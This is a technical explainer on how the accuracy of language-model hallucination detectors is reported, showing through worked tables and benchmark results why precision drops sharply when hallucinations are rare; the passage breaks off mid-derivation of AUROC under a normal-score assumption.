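# How the accuracy of hallucination detectors is reported when hallucinations are rare

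## What a detector outputs and how its result is counted

A hallucination detector estimates how likely a language model's text is to contain false or unsupported content. Some detectors use only the text, while others use the probabilities the model assigned to its words or the model's internal activations. Researchers test a detector on outputs they have already checked and publish a figure for how well its results match their findings. Other people then run the detector on outputs that nobody has checked.

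Published figures are often high. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained small classifiers on the activations of language models to find invented names, dates and citations. They report an AUROC of 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, meaning that a random hallucinated item scores higher than a random faithful one 90% of the time. Semantic entropy, an older method that samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, reached 0.71. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, report an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977 for their detector, and an accuracy of 93.2% for a variant that averages 20 passes over each item.

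A person looking at a flagged answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. None of the figures above is that probability. Calculating it requires knowing how the researchers counted results and how common hallucinations are in the answers that the person sees.

### From text to a reported number

Producing a published accuracy figure takes five steps. The generator, which is the language model being checked, writes an answer. The detector scores the answer, usually with higher values for more suspect text. Someone picks a threshold, and every answer that scores above it is flagged. Separately, a labelling rule determines which answers are hallucinated. A metric then summarises how well the scores or flags match the labels in one number. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) holds generation, labelling and metric constant in a benchmark of 16 detectors, because earlier studies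 had varied the generator, the prompts and the datasets along with the detector.

Detectors get their scores in different ways. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), one kind of detector is a language model that reads the context, question and answer and outputs a single word, True for hallucinated or False for supported. Its score is the probability of True. The threshold is the value that gives the best F1 on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples reserved for such choices. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for instruction-following models, also sets its F1 threshold on a validation set.

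A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of error. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as checkers of bibliographic references and measured the average gap between each model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, which was 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some detectors, including several in *SHAM-Bench* (2026), give no score and only mark the passages they classify as hallucinated, so they have no threshold to adjust and there is no way to compute an AUROC.

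### Tokens, claims and whole answers

Results may be counted by token (a word or a fragment of one), passage, claim or whole answer. Li and colleagues count whole answers, since finer units are hard to define consistently across summaries, program code and trivia questions. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), every token has one score from the detector and another from the reference annotation, and a cut-off turns the annotation scores into yes-or-no labels before counting. Obeso and colleagues score tokens but count entities, such as names, dates and citations. Each entity receives the highest score of any token inside it, and their AUROC of 0.90 refers to entities.

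The unit of counting affects how rare hallucinations appear to be. If an answer makes twenty claims and one is false, it adds one hallucinated item out of twenty when the unit is the claim, but one out of one when the unit is the answer. The share can be very small when the unit is the token. In one test set of *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a hallucination begins at only 2.4% of tokens.

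Whether results are counted by token or by hallucination also affects how complete the detection appears. Suppose a text contains two hallucinations, a false passage of 38 tokens and a false date of 2 tokens, and a detector marks only the passage. It has caught 95% of the hallucinated tokens but only half of the hallucinations. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in medical imaging in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. A program can find nearly all the diseased volume in a scan and still miss entire lesions.

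### Which items are hallucinated

A positive is an item that the labelling rule marks as hallucinated, and a negative is one that it marks as faithful or correct. As in medical testing, "positive" refers to what the test looks for. Three kinds of labelling rule are common. In human annotation, people check each item and label it. With word overlap, a program marks an answer as hallucinated if it shares too little wording with a reference answer. With a model as judge, a second language model labels the item, often with access to a reference answer or search results.

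The choice of labeling rule can greatly change a detector's measured accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares overlap labels with labels from a judge, GPT-4o-mini, on the same answers. One detector it tests uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words of an answer were for the generator. On Mistral-7B's answers to a set of real search queries, this detector has an AUROC of 0.852 under the overlap rule and 0.584 under the judge. Part of the reason is that overlap labels depend on features of an answer, such as its length, that have little to do with truth.

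Smaller labelling decisions also affect the results. *The Illusion of Progress* counts an answer such as "I don't know" as a hallucination, whereas Li and colleagues, who also use GPT-4o-mini as their judge, exclude such answers. If a generator declines to answer 100 of 1,000 questions, the first convention adds 100 positives to the test set and the second adds none. Kim and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity over whether a reference to a real paper with the wrong conference is a hallucinated citation. When they rescored the references that describe a real work inaccurately, a different checker ranked first.

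The labels also contain errors. Obeso and colleagues got theirs from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. To test it, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as errors. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with its labels on 84%. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so these rates are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the labels in the actual test set.

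### Counting the flags

Take 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, and a detector that flags 80% of the hallucinated answers and 10% of the faithful ones. Call it the running detector. Its verdicts fall into four groups:

| | Hallucinated | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 (true flags) | 50 (false flags) | 450 |
| Not flagged | 100 (misses) | 450 (correct passes) | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

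The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

- Base rate, the share of all items that are hallucinated: 500 / 1,000 = 0.50. Some papers call it prevalence.
- Recall, the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags: 400 / 500 = 0.80. Other names are detection rate, true positive rate and sensitivity.
- False positive rate (FPR), the share of faithful items that the detector wrongly flags: 50 / 500 = 0.10.
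- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated: 400 / 450 = 0.89. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84.

For someone reading a flagged answer, the relevant measure is precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. Half of all answers in this batch are hallucinated, compared with 89% of the flagged ones. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it may seem, since 100 of the 550 unflagged answers, or 18%, are hallucinated.

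The FPR is the percentage of faithful answers that are flagged, not the percentage of flags that are wrong. The 50 false flags are 10% of the faithful answers and 11% of the flags, but these percentages are close only because of the mix of answers in this example. They differ widely in *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark on scientific peer reviews. Expert annotators found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 authentic reviews. A fine-tuned detector flagged 272 reviews, including all 20, which gives a recall of 100% and an FPR of 22.1%. Yet 252 of the 272 flags, or 93%, were false, because precision falls when hallucinations are rare.

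Each false flag takes someone time to check. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) ran an automatic checker over the references in its submissions and found that the checker had a significant false positive rate. For instance, it would flag a reference to a paper whose non-English title the submitting authors had translated into English. The organisers therefore had at least three people look at every submission with a flagged reference before rejecting any.

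In terms of counts, F1 is twice the true flags divided by the sum of twice the true flags, the false flags and the misses, which here gives 800 / (800 + 50 + 100) = 0.84. The formula does not include the 450 correct passes. *SHAM-Bench* uses F1 at token level partly for this reason, as most tokens are not hallucinated and a metric that counted correct passes would be high for almost any system.

Metric names are less reliable than their formulas. Reinke and colleagues looked at 138 biomedical imaging competitions and found three whose organisers had unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same metric. They also trace a widely copied definition of "precision", which includes misses in the denominator, to a 2018 competition on cell images. The detector in the running example would have a precision of 400 / 550, or 0.73, under that definition.

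Recall also takes more work to measure than precision, because someone has to find the hallucinations among the unflagged items as well as check the flagged ones, and there are usually far more unflagged items. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited the questions on which an automatic verifier had flagged something. That was enough to compute precision, but not to estimate how many errors were among the claims the verifier had accepted, so the experts examined a further 100 accepted claims. Of these, 11 came from a group that a judge model had disputed. That group made up under 4% of all accepted claims, so the estimate had to give those 11 less weight. Counting all 100 claims equally would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

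### Score, threshold and test set

A reported number can depend on how the detector's score orders the items, where the threshold lies, and what the test set contains. AUROC depends only on the order, so it needs no threshold. Recall and FPR also depend on the threshold, and the pair (recall, FPR) at a given threshold is the detector's operating point, which is (0.80, 0.10) in the running example. Precision and F1 depend on both the operating point and the test set's base rate.

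The results of Chundru and Biswas show that accuracy can improve with little change in how well a detector orders items. Averaging 20 passes over each item raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, while AUROC, which measures the ordering, rose only from 0.977 to 0.978. The accuracy gain came from items near the threshold that now fell on the right side of it. Another variant, which combined several signals in a regression, had nearly the same accuracy (93.1%) but a lower AUROC of 0.960.

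An operating point has to be reported with both its recall and its FPR. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had similar recall, catching 90.6% and 91.1% of the hallucinated references, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 15.4% of the valid references and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70.2%. Obeso and colleagues set the threshold where the FPR is 10% and report the recall there. Their classifier with the AUROC of 0.90 has a recall of 0.72 at that point, somewhat below that of the running detector, and they consider this insufficient for production use. For comparison, their labelling model had a recall of about 0.81 and an FPR of about 0.16 on the planted errors.

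The mix of wrong and correct answers in a test set can strongly affect a detector's precision even when nobody has tuned anything. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a detector with a modest AUROC of 0.693 on multiple-choice science questions. At one threshold, it flags 56.9% of the wrong answers and 29.7% of the correct ones, with a precision of 85.2%. But the test set has three wrong answers for every correct one, so flagging every answer would already give a precision of 75%. With equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, the same threshold would give a precision of 0.569 / (0.569 + 0.297), or 66%.

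Recall and FPR do not change when only the mix of faithful and hallucinated answers changes. If the number of faithful answers doubles, the detector in our running example raises twice as many false flags, and its FPR stays at 10%. Kim and colleagues call these two metrics prevalence-independent and prefer them for that reason. But this independence holds only if the added items resemble the old ones. The FPR of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 15.4% to 20.5% on a second split of Kim and colleagues' benchmark, which had different references built by the same methods. AUROC also varies with the material. Li and colleagues report that SAPLMA, a detector that reads the generator's hidden states, reached 0.93 on tool-use tasks and 0.67 on news summaries, although the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the text in both cases.

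## Why precision changes with the base rate of hallucinations

If a detector's recall and FPR are fixed, its precision depends on how common hallucinations are in the text it checks. The detector in the running example, with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, has a precision of 0.89 when half of the answers are hallucinated. When only 2% are, its precision is 0.14, and about six of every seven flags are false. Precision falls because there are far more faithful answers to flag by mistake for each hallucinated answer.

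### The precision formula

Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the FPR. Hallucinated items make up a share π of all items and the detector flags a share R of them, so true flags amount to πR of all items. Faithful items make up the remaining 1 − π and the detector flags a share F of them, so false flags amount to (1 − π)F. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

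This is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. For 1,000 answers and the running detector it gives the following counts.

| Base rate | Hallucinated answers | True flags | False flags | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 2 | 0.07 |

From the top row to the bottom, false flags only double, while true flags fall by a factor of 50. The detector catches four of every five hallucinations in both rows, but the bottom row has far fewer hallucinations.

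The same relation is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives:

odds that a flag is right = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The first factor is the odds that an item is hallucinated before the detector runs. The second, R/F, depends only on the detector's operating point, and medical statisticians call it the positive likelihood ratio. For the example detector it is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, so a flag multiplies the odds of a hallucination by eight. At a base rate of 50%, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, which gives a precision of 8/9. At 2%, it raises them from 1:49 to 8:49, which gives a precision of 8/57. If R and F are equal, as they are for a detector that flags everything, the ratio is 1 and a flag doesn't change the odds.

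The odds form also shows that flags are wrong more often than right when the base rate is below F / (R + F), which is 11% for the detector in the running example. When the base rate is well below that point, precision is roughly π × R / F, so halving the base rate roughly halves the precision.

Unflagged answers are less likely to be hallucinated when hallucinations are rarer. At a base rate of 50%, 18% of the answers that the example detector leaves unflagged are hallucinated. At a base rate of 2%, the figure is 4 in 886, or 0.5%. That figure is low in large part because only 2% of all answers are hallucinated to begin with.

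Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the drop in precision on real data. Their detector marks sudden moves in the price of a stock-index future as economic announcements, and every flag can be checked against official records. On 140 dates from the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, all of which had an announcement, the detector's precision was 100%. On 200 first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had one, it was 91%. On 1,569 business days from around the middle of the month, 10.5% of which had one, it was 18.3%. For the mid-month days, the formula gives 17.7%, whereas averaging the results from the Federal Reserve dates and the Fridays gives 95.5%.

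The data are prices rather than text, and the agreement is partly by construction, because Huang and colleagues used the recall from the same mid-month days in the formula. By their counts, recall was about 0.66 on those days, against 0.90 on the Federal Reserve dates. Their example therefore supports the arithmetic better than it supports applying recall measured in one setting to another. It also shows that a test set made up almost entirely of positives reveals little about the FPR. The detector's FPR was about 0.36, but the Federal Reserve dates included no negatives, so a test on those dates alone could not have measured it.

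### The FPR that a target precision requires

Solving the formula for F gives the highest FPR at which a detector can still reach a target precision P:

F = R × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

With recall held at 0.80, the limits are as follows.

| Base rate | FPR for precision 0.5 | FPR for precision 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.0099 |
| 2% | 0.016 | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.0081 | 0.0009 |

At a base rate of 2%, the example detector's FPR would have to fall about sixfold for half of its flags to be right. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall about 55-fold, to 0.0018, which is fewer than two false flags per 1,000 faithful answers.

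When hallucinations are rare, better recall cannot make up for a high FPR. If the detector in the running example caught every hallucination and kept its FPR of 0.10, its precision at a 2% base rate would rise only from 0.14 to 0.17. Halving the FPR with recall unchanged would raise it to 0.25. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and FPR, so it improves precision only if the FPR falls proportionally more than recall.

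Published operating points can be far from these limits. If 2% of the entities in a text were invented, the entity classifier of Obeso and colleagues, which has a recall of 0.72 at a false positive rate of 10%, would have a precision of 13%.

### Citation checkers on HALLMARK

HALLMARK, the benchmark of reference checkers by Kim and colleagues, shows how much the conversion can change how real systems are judged. Its valid references come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and most are to papers at five large machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made hallucinated references by altering fields of real ones, for instance by swapping the author list or changing a word or two of the title. They also had language models invent references, wrote some difficult cases by hand and collected 108 hallucinated references from the real world. The benchmark has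 2,526 entries covering 14 types of hallucination.

In the development split of 1,119 entries, 54.2% are hallucinated. The share is this high by design, because comparing checkers type by type requires enough examples of every type. Kim and colleagues therefore also computed each checker's precision at base rates of 1% to 5%, which they consider realistic for a conference. The table shows a selection of these results. The R/F column and some of the values at 1% are calculated from their recall and FPR. "DOI lookup" is a simple program that only tests whether a reference's digital identifier exists.

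| Checker | Recall | FPR | R/F | F1 on the split | Precision at 1% | at 2% | at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 0.627 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 5.9 | 0.890 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 5.7 | 0.893 | 5.4% | 10.4% | 23.0% |
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 5.1 | 0.347 | 4.9% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
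| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 | 0.766 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1.3 | 0.727 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

GPT-5.1 has a higher F1 score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.766 against 0.627. But at a base rate of 2%, only one in 25 of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, compared with about one in six of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Checkers rank in the same order by precision at every base rate. In the odds form, the base-rate odds multiply R/F by the same amount for every checker run on the same references, so the checker with the higher R/F always has the higher precision. A benchmark with an unrealistic base rate can therefore still be used to rank checkers by precision, provided that their recall and FPR are the same in real use.

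The ordering by F1 has no such guarantee. In terms of the same quantities,

F1 = 2πR / (π + πR + (1 − π)F)

and the weight on the FPR is 1 − π, which is small when hallucinations are common. On a split with 54.2% hallucinated entries, the 41% of valid references that GPT-5.1 wrongly flags cost it little, and flagging every entry would already give an F1 of 0.70. At a base rate of 2%, with the same recall and FPR, the F1 of GPT-5.1 would be 0.08 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.24. The two curves cross at a base rate of about 30%, so the authors of a benchmark can determine which of the two wins on F1 by choosing how many hallucinated entries to include.

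A checker with a high R/F can still be the wrong choice for some purposes. The DOI lookup has nearly the same R/F as Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet it misses 78% of the hallucinated references. In a set of 1,000 references of which 20 are hallucinated, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch nine or ten hallucinations and raise 49 false flags, while Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 18 and raise 151 false flags. Each additional hallucination found by Claude Opus 4.7 would require a person to make about 13 more checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is and how many flags people have time to check. Kim and colleagues recommend a low FPR when reviewers' time is limited, and high recall when a fabricated reference in print would be much worse than an unnecessary check.

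When FPRs are low, small scoring decisions have large effects on precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no verdict on about 3% of the references, and the figures above exclude them. Counting them as flags raises its FPR from 0.050 to 0.074, which lowers its precision at a 2% base rate from 16% to 12%.

F1 can also improve when precision at a low base rate does not. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 to look up references in bibliographic databases, its recall rose from 0.837 to 0.967 and its F1 from 0.766 to 0.816. But its FPR also rose, from 0.411 to 0.478, so R/F stayed at about 2.0 and precision at a 2% base rate at 4.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute the false flags to the model's tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it, even though each database lacks many real papers.

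The best results on HALLMARK came from a two-stage system where a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, decides the clear cases and a language model checks the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the system had a recall of 0.990 and an FPR of 0.037, which would give a precision of about 35% at a 2% base rate. Kim and colleagues treat this performance as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark.

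Commercial models such as GPT-5.2 also had high FPRs on CiteAudit, another citation-checking benchmark. They flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. With an FPR of one half and a 2% base rate, even a checker that caught every hallucinated reference would have a precision of only 4%.

The organisers of ICLR had this problem with their own checker, which compared references with several bibliographic databases and web search results. Area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee a group of submissions) examined its flags first, the programme chairs then checked each one again by hand, and authors could appeal against a rejection. The organisers do not report the false positive rate or the number of flags, so outsiders cannot calculate the checker's precision.

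ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. If each had listed 40 references, and 2% of all the references were hallucinated, about 765,000 would have been real. A checker with a false positive rate of 5% would have wrongly flagged about 38,000 of those real references.

### How common hallucinations are in real use

Kim and colleagues call their range of 1% to 5% realistic for conferences, but caution that published findings support only a rough estimate. One reason is that audits tend to count papers, while the precision of a reference checker depends on the share of references that are hallucinated. They cite an audit by GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, which found hallucinated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Most references in an affected paper are probably real, so the share of hallucinated references would be well below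 1.1%.

Another audit by the same company also suggests a low rate. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports a scan of 300 submissions. If each submission had 40 references, 50 hallucinations would be 0.4% of the references. After an automated system flagged possible problems, the computational linguistics conference ACL found that over 100 of the papers it had accepted for 2026 cited non-existent literature. All of these counts omit hallucinations the software missed, so the true rates are higher by an unknown amount. Still, they suggest that a base rate of 2% may be too high for references in conference papers. At a base rate of 0.5%, the precision of Claude Opus 4.7 would be 2.9%.

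Hallucinations can be much more common in references taken directly from a chatbot. HALLMARK includes a supplementary set of 341 ChatGPT-generated citations that researchers verified by hand in 2023, and 169 of them, about half, are hallucinated. At that base rate, Claude Opus 4.7 would have a precision of about 85% if its recall and FPR were the same as on the development split. The checker's flags may therefore be useful to an author checking a bibliography that a chatbot has just written, even though most of its flags on conference submissions are false.

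The most direct figures for general chatbot answers come from system cards, the testing reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) gives error rates on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. The last column below shows the precision that the detector from the running example would have if it checked whole responses for major errors.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Precision of the running detector |
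|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 67% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 69% |

A detector's flags are less likely to be correct when the generator is more accurate. If someone switched from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and kept the same detector, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 69% to 29%, assuming the detector's recall and FPR are the same on both models' answers.

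### From claims to answers

The share of answers that contain an error can be much higher than the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and each is independently wrong 2% of the time. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 0.67, so about 33% of answers contain an error. The base rate is then 2% for a detector that scores claims and about 33% for one that scores answers.

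Independence is a strong assumption, because errors tend to occur together. A model that misidentifies a person will probably also get the dates and places wrong. If each answer has 20 claims and 2% of all claims are wrong, the share of answers with an error could range from 2%, if every claim in those answers is wrong, to 40%, if no answer has more than one error.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show that a calculation assuming independent errors can be far from the measured rate. Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained about 7.5 claims on average, and 4.5% of the claims were wrong. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of responses would contain at least one, but OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8%. The gap is partly due to the response figure leaving out minor errors, and errors clustering in the same responses may explain some of the rest. A developer has to measure both base rates,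 because the rate for responses can't be calculated from the rate for claims.

The detector's own errors add up over an answer too. Suppose the recall of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10 from the running example apply to single claims, and a user sees a warning on any answer with at least one flagged claim. If flags are independent, 88% of entirely correct 20-claim answers carry a warning (1 − 0.9²⁰). At a claim-level base rate of 2%, 91% of all answers carry a warning, and 36% of those contain an error, barely more than the 33% of all answers that do. Keeping the FPR for whole answers at 10% would require an FPR of about 0.5% for claims. The recall, FPR and base rate in the formula must therefore all be measured on the same unit, either claims or whole answers.

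For GPT-5.2, OpenAI again measured error rates per claim and per response on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using a language model with web access as the grader. When it announced the model, OpenAI said that the rate per claim is much lower because most responses contain several claims, and that the graders make mistakes themselves. Aigazine, a news site, reports errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. For GPT-5 Thinking, it reports 1.1% and 7.3%, while OpenAI's earlier card gives 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine's numbers are right, the later error rate for nominally the same model is about a quarter of the earlier one per claim, but higher per response. The prompts, the grader and the tools available to the model may all have differed.

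Two of OpenAI's 2026 system cards concentrate on harder material. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results for fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that these results do not reflect how common errors are in production. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, and includes a similar warning. Such sets are useful for comparing models because errors are frequent enough to count, but a base rate taken from them would overstate a detector's precision in production.

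Expert text can have low rates as well. Among the authentic peer reviews in *HalluPeer*, the base rate was 1.7%.

### Reporting precision over a range

Every conversion above assumes that recall and FPR stay fixed when the base rate changes. They often change in real use because the hallucinations, the faithful text and the generator differ from those in the test set. In HALLMARK, for example, GPT-5.1's FPR was 75.9% instead of 41.1% on valid references to papers from 2024 and 2025, most of them too recent to be in its training data. At that FPR, its precision at a 2% base rate could not exceed 2.6% even with perfect recall. In a smaller test on 150 entries, rewording the prompt changed the model's FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points.

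A detector's FPR can change even when the setup appears unchanged. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the development split through a hosted service and measured an FPR of 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. With a recall of 0.906 in both cases, that difference alone would reduce its precision at a 2% base rate from 20% to 11%. In the prompt test, the ordering of the models was more stable than the rates, so a published ranking may hold up better than any precision calculated from a published FPR.

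The base rate is usually less certain still, and the detector's flags are a poor guide to it. In principle one can work backwards. If a detector flags a share q of all items, then q = πR + (1 − π)F, and so

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

The running detector flags 11.4% of answers when the base rate is 2%. If its FPR is uncertain by one percentage point, the same flag rate could imply a base rate of 3.4% (with an FPR of 9%) or 0.6% (with an FPR of 11%). Most flags are false when hallucinations are this rare, so a small error in the FPR can change the estimate greatly. The error rates in system cards have the same problem, because a grading model is itself a detector. Estimating a low base rate well requires people to check a random sample of all items, both flagged and unflagged.

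If no one has measured the base rate, a single precision figure depends on an unstated guess about it. Kim and colleagues calculate precision at seven base rates between 0.5% and 30%. Over that range, the precision of Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 2.9% to 71.6%, and that of GPT-5.1 rises from 1.0% to 46.6%. For the detector in the running example, a user who believes that between 0.5% and 10% of answers are hallucinated should expect a precision between 4% and 47%. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make a related proposal in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* for systems that intervene in video and voice calls when they detect a possible impostor. They want evaluators to report the precision of those interventions together with the assumed base rate of attacks.

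Recall and FPR need enough decimal places for readers to calculate precision. An FPR reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. At a recall of 0.80 and a base rate of 2%, precision could therefore be anywhere from 77% down to 52%.

Different parts of one stream may also need separate precision figures. The detector tested by Huang and colleagues had a precision of 41% over all three of their sets of dates, but this did not match its precision on any single set. Similarly, if a chatbot answers both simple factual questions and requests for obscure citations, a single precision for all flags would be too low for the citations and too high for the simple questions.

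## AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve

Readers can calculate a detector's precision at a given base rate from its recall and FPR, but many papers instead report AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.90 can differ several-fold in precision at the same recall and base rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects precision, but it depends on the share of hallucinated items in the test set.

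### The ROC curve and its area

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The example below has eight answers, three hallucinated and five faithful. Each row lowers the threshold just enough to flag one more answer.

| Score of the added answer | Its label | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
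| 0.95 | hallucinated | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | faithful | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | hallucinated | 2/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.70 | faithful | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | faithful | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.40 | hallucinated | 1 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.30 | faithful | 1 | 4/5 | 3/7 |
| 0.10 | faithful | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing. Each hallucinated answer moves it up by 1/3, and each faithful answer moves it right by 1/5. Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve, with a width of 1/5 and a height equal to the recall reached so far. The five columns have heights of 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is 11/15, or 0.73.

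This area is also the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random faithful one. Each column belongs to one faithful answer, and its height is the share of hallucinated answers that score above that answer. Its area is therefore the number of those hallucinated answers divided by 3 × 5, the total number of pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer. Adding up the columns gives the share of pairs in which the hallucinated answer scores higher, which is 11 out of 15. The same argument works for any number of items.

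If the answers at 0.60 and 0.40 had the same score, that pair would be ranked neither correctly nor incorrectly, so the area would depend on how ties are handled. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to draw the curve through a tie. Here, putting the hallucinated answer first gives an area of 12/15, putting the faithful one first gives 11/15, and drawing a sloping line between the two points gives 11.5/15. The sloping line matches the usual definition, which counts a tie as half a correct pair.

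### Why the base rate has no effect on AUROC

Recall and FPR do not change when only the proportion of hallucinated answers changes, so neither does the ROC curve. Suppose the test set contained ten copies of each faithful answer. The base rate would fall from 3/8 to 3/53, but each pair would occur ten times, so the AUROC would still be 0.73. At a threshold of 0.80, however, the detector would raise ten false flags and two true ones, and its precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.17.

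*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, gives this invariance as one reason for using AUROC as its main metric. Its other reasons are that AUROC needs no threshold and has a simple meaning as a probability about pairs. The paper also notes that its six test sets differ in the balance of labels. Four are split evenly, and the smaller class makes up about 31% of the other two, so the balance varies less than base rates do in real use, and no set has a base rate near 2%.

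Li and colleagues also use AUROC as the main metric in their benchmark, following earlier papers. It lets them compare the 16 detectors, whose scores are on different scales, without choosing a threshold for each. A model's stated confidence, for example, ranges from 0 to 1, while perplexity starts at 1 and has no fixed upper limit. An appendix also lists AUPRC and the FPR at 95% recall as metrics, but the results tables contain only AUROC.

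A metric with no threshold still requires a decision about which end of the score means "hallucinated". An AUROC below 0.5 means the ordering is worse than chance, and reversing the score changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report values below 0.5 without reversing the score. One of their methods, which measures how much the model's activations vary between repeated answers, has an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and they note that reversing the score would give 0.73. Li and colleagues choose the direction of scores on the test set itself, and none of the AUROCs in their tables is below 0.5.

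Choosing the better direction on the test set inflates the AUROC of weak detectors, especially when the set is small. One of Li and colleagues' test sets has 33 answers. If 10 belong to one class and 23 to the other, a random score has an average AUROC of 0.50 when the direction is fixed in advance, but about 0.59 when the better direction is always chosen.

### What an AUROC of 0.90 means for precision

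AUROC does not provide a threshold or a precision. It also weights every part of the FPR axis equally, although much of the axis is irrelevant in practice. Over half of the axis, the detector flags more than half of all faithful answers. The detector in the running example needs an FPR below 0.016 to reach a precision of 0.5 at a 2% base rate, which restricts it to the leftmost 1.6% of the axis.

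To get from AUROC to precision, one has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Let the faithful scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the hallucinated scores mean d and standard deviation 1. The difference between a random hallucinated score and a random faithful one is then normal with mean d and variance 2, so

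AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

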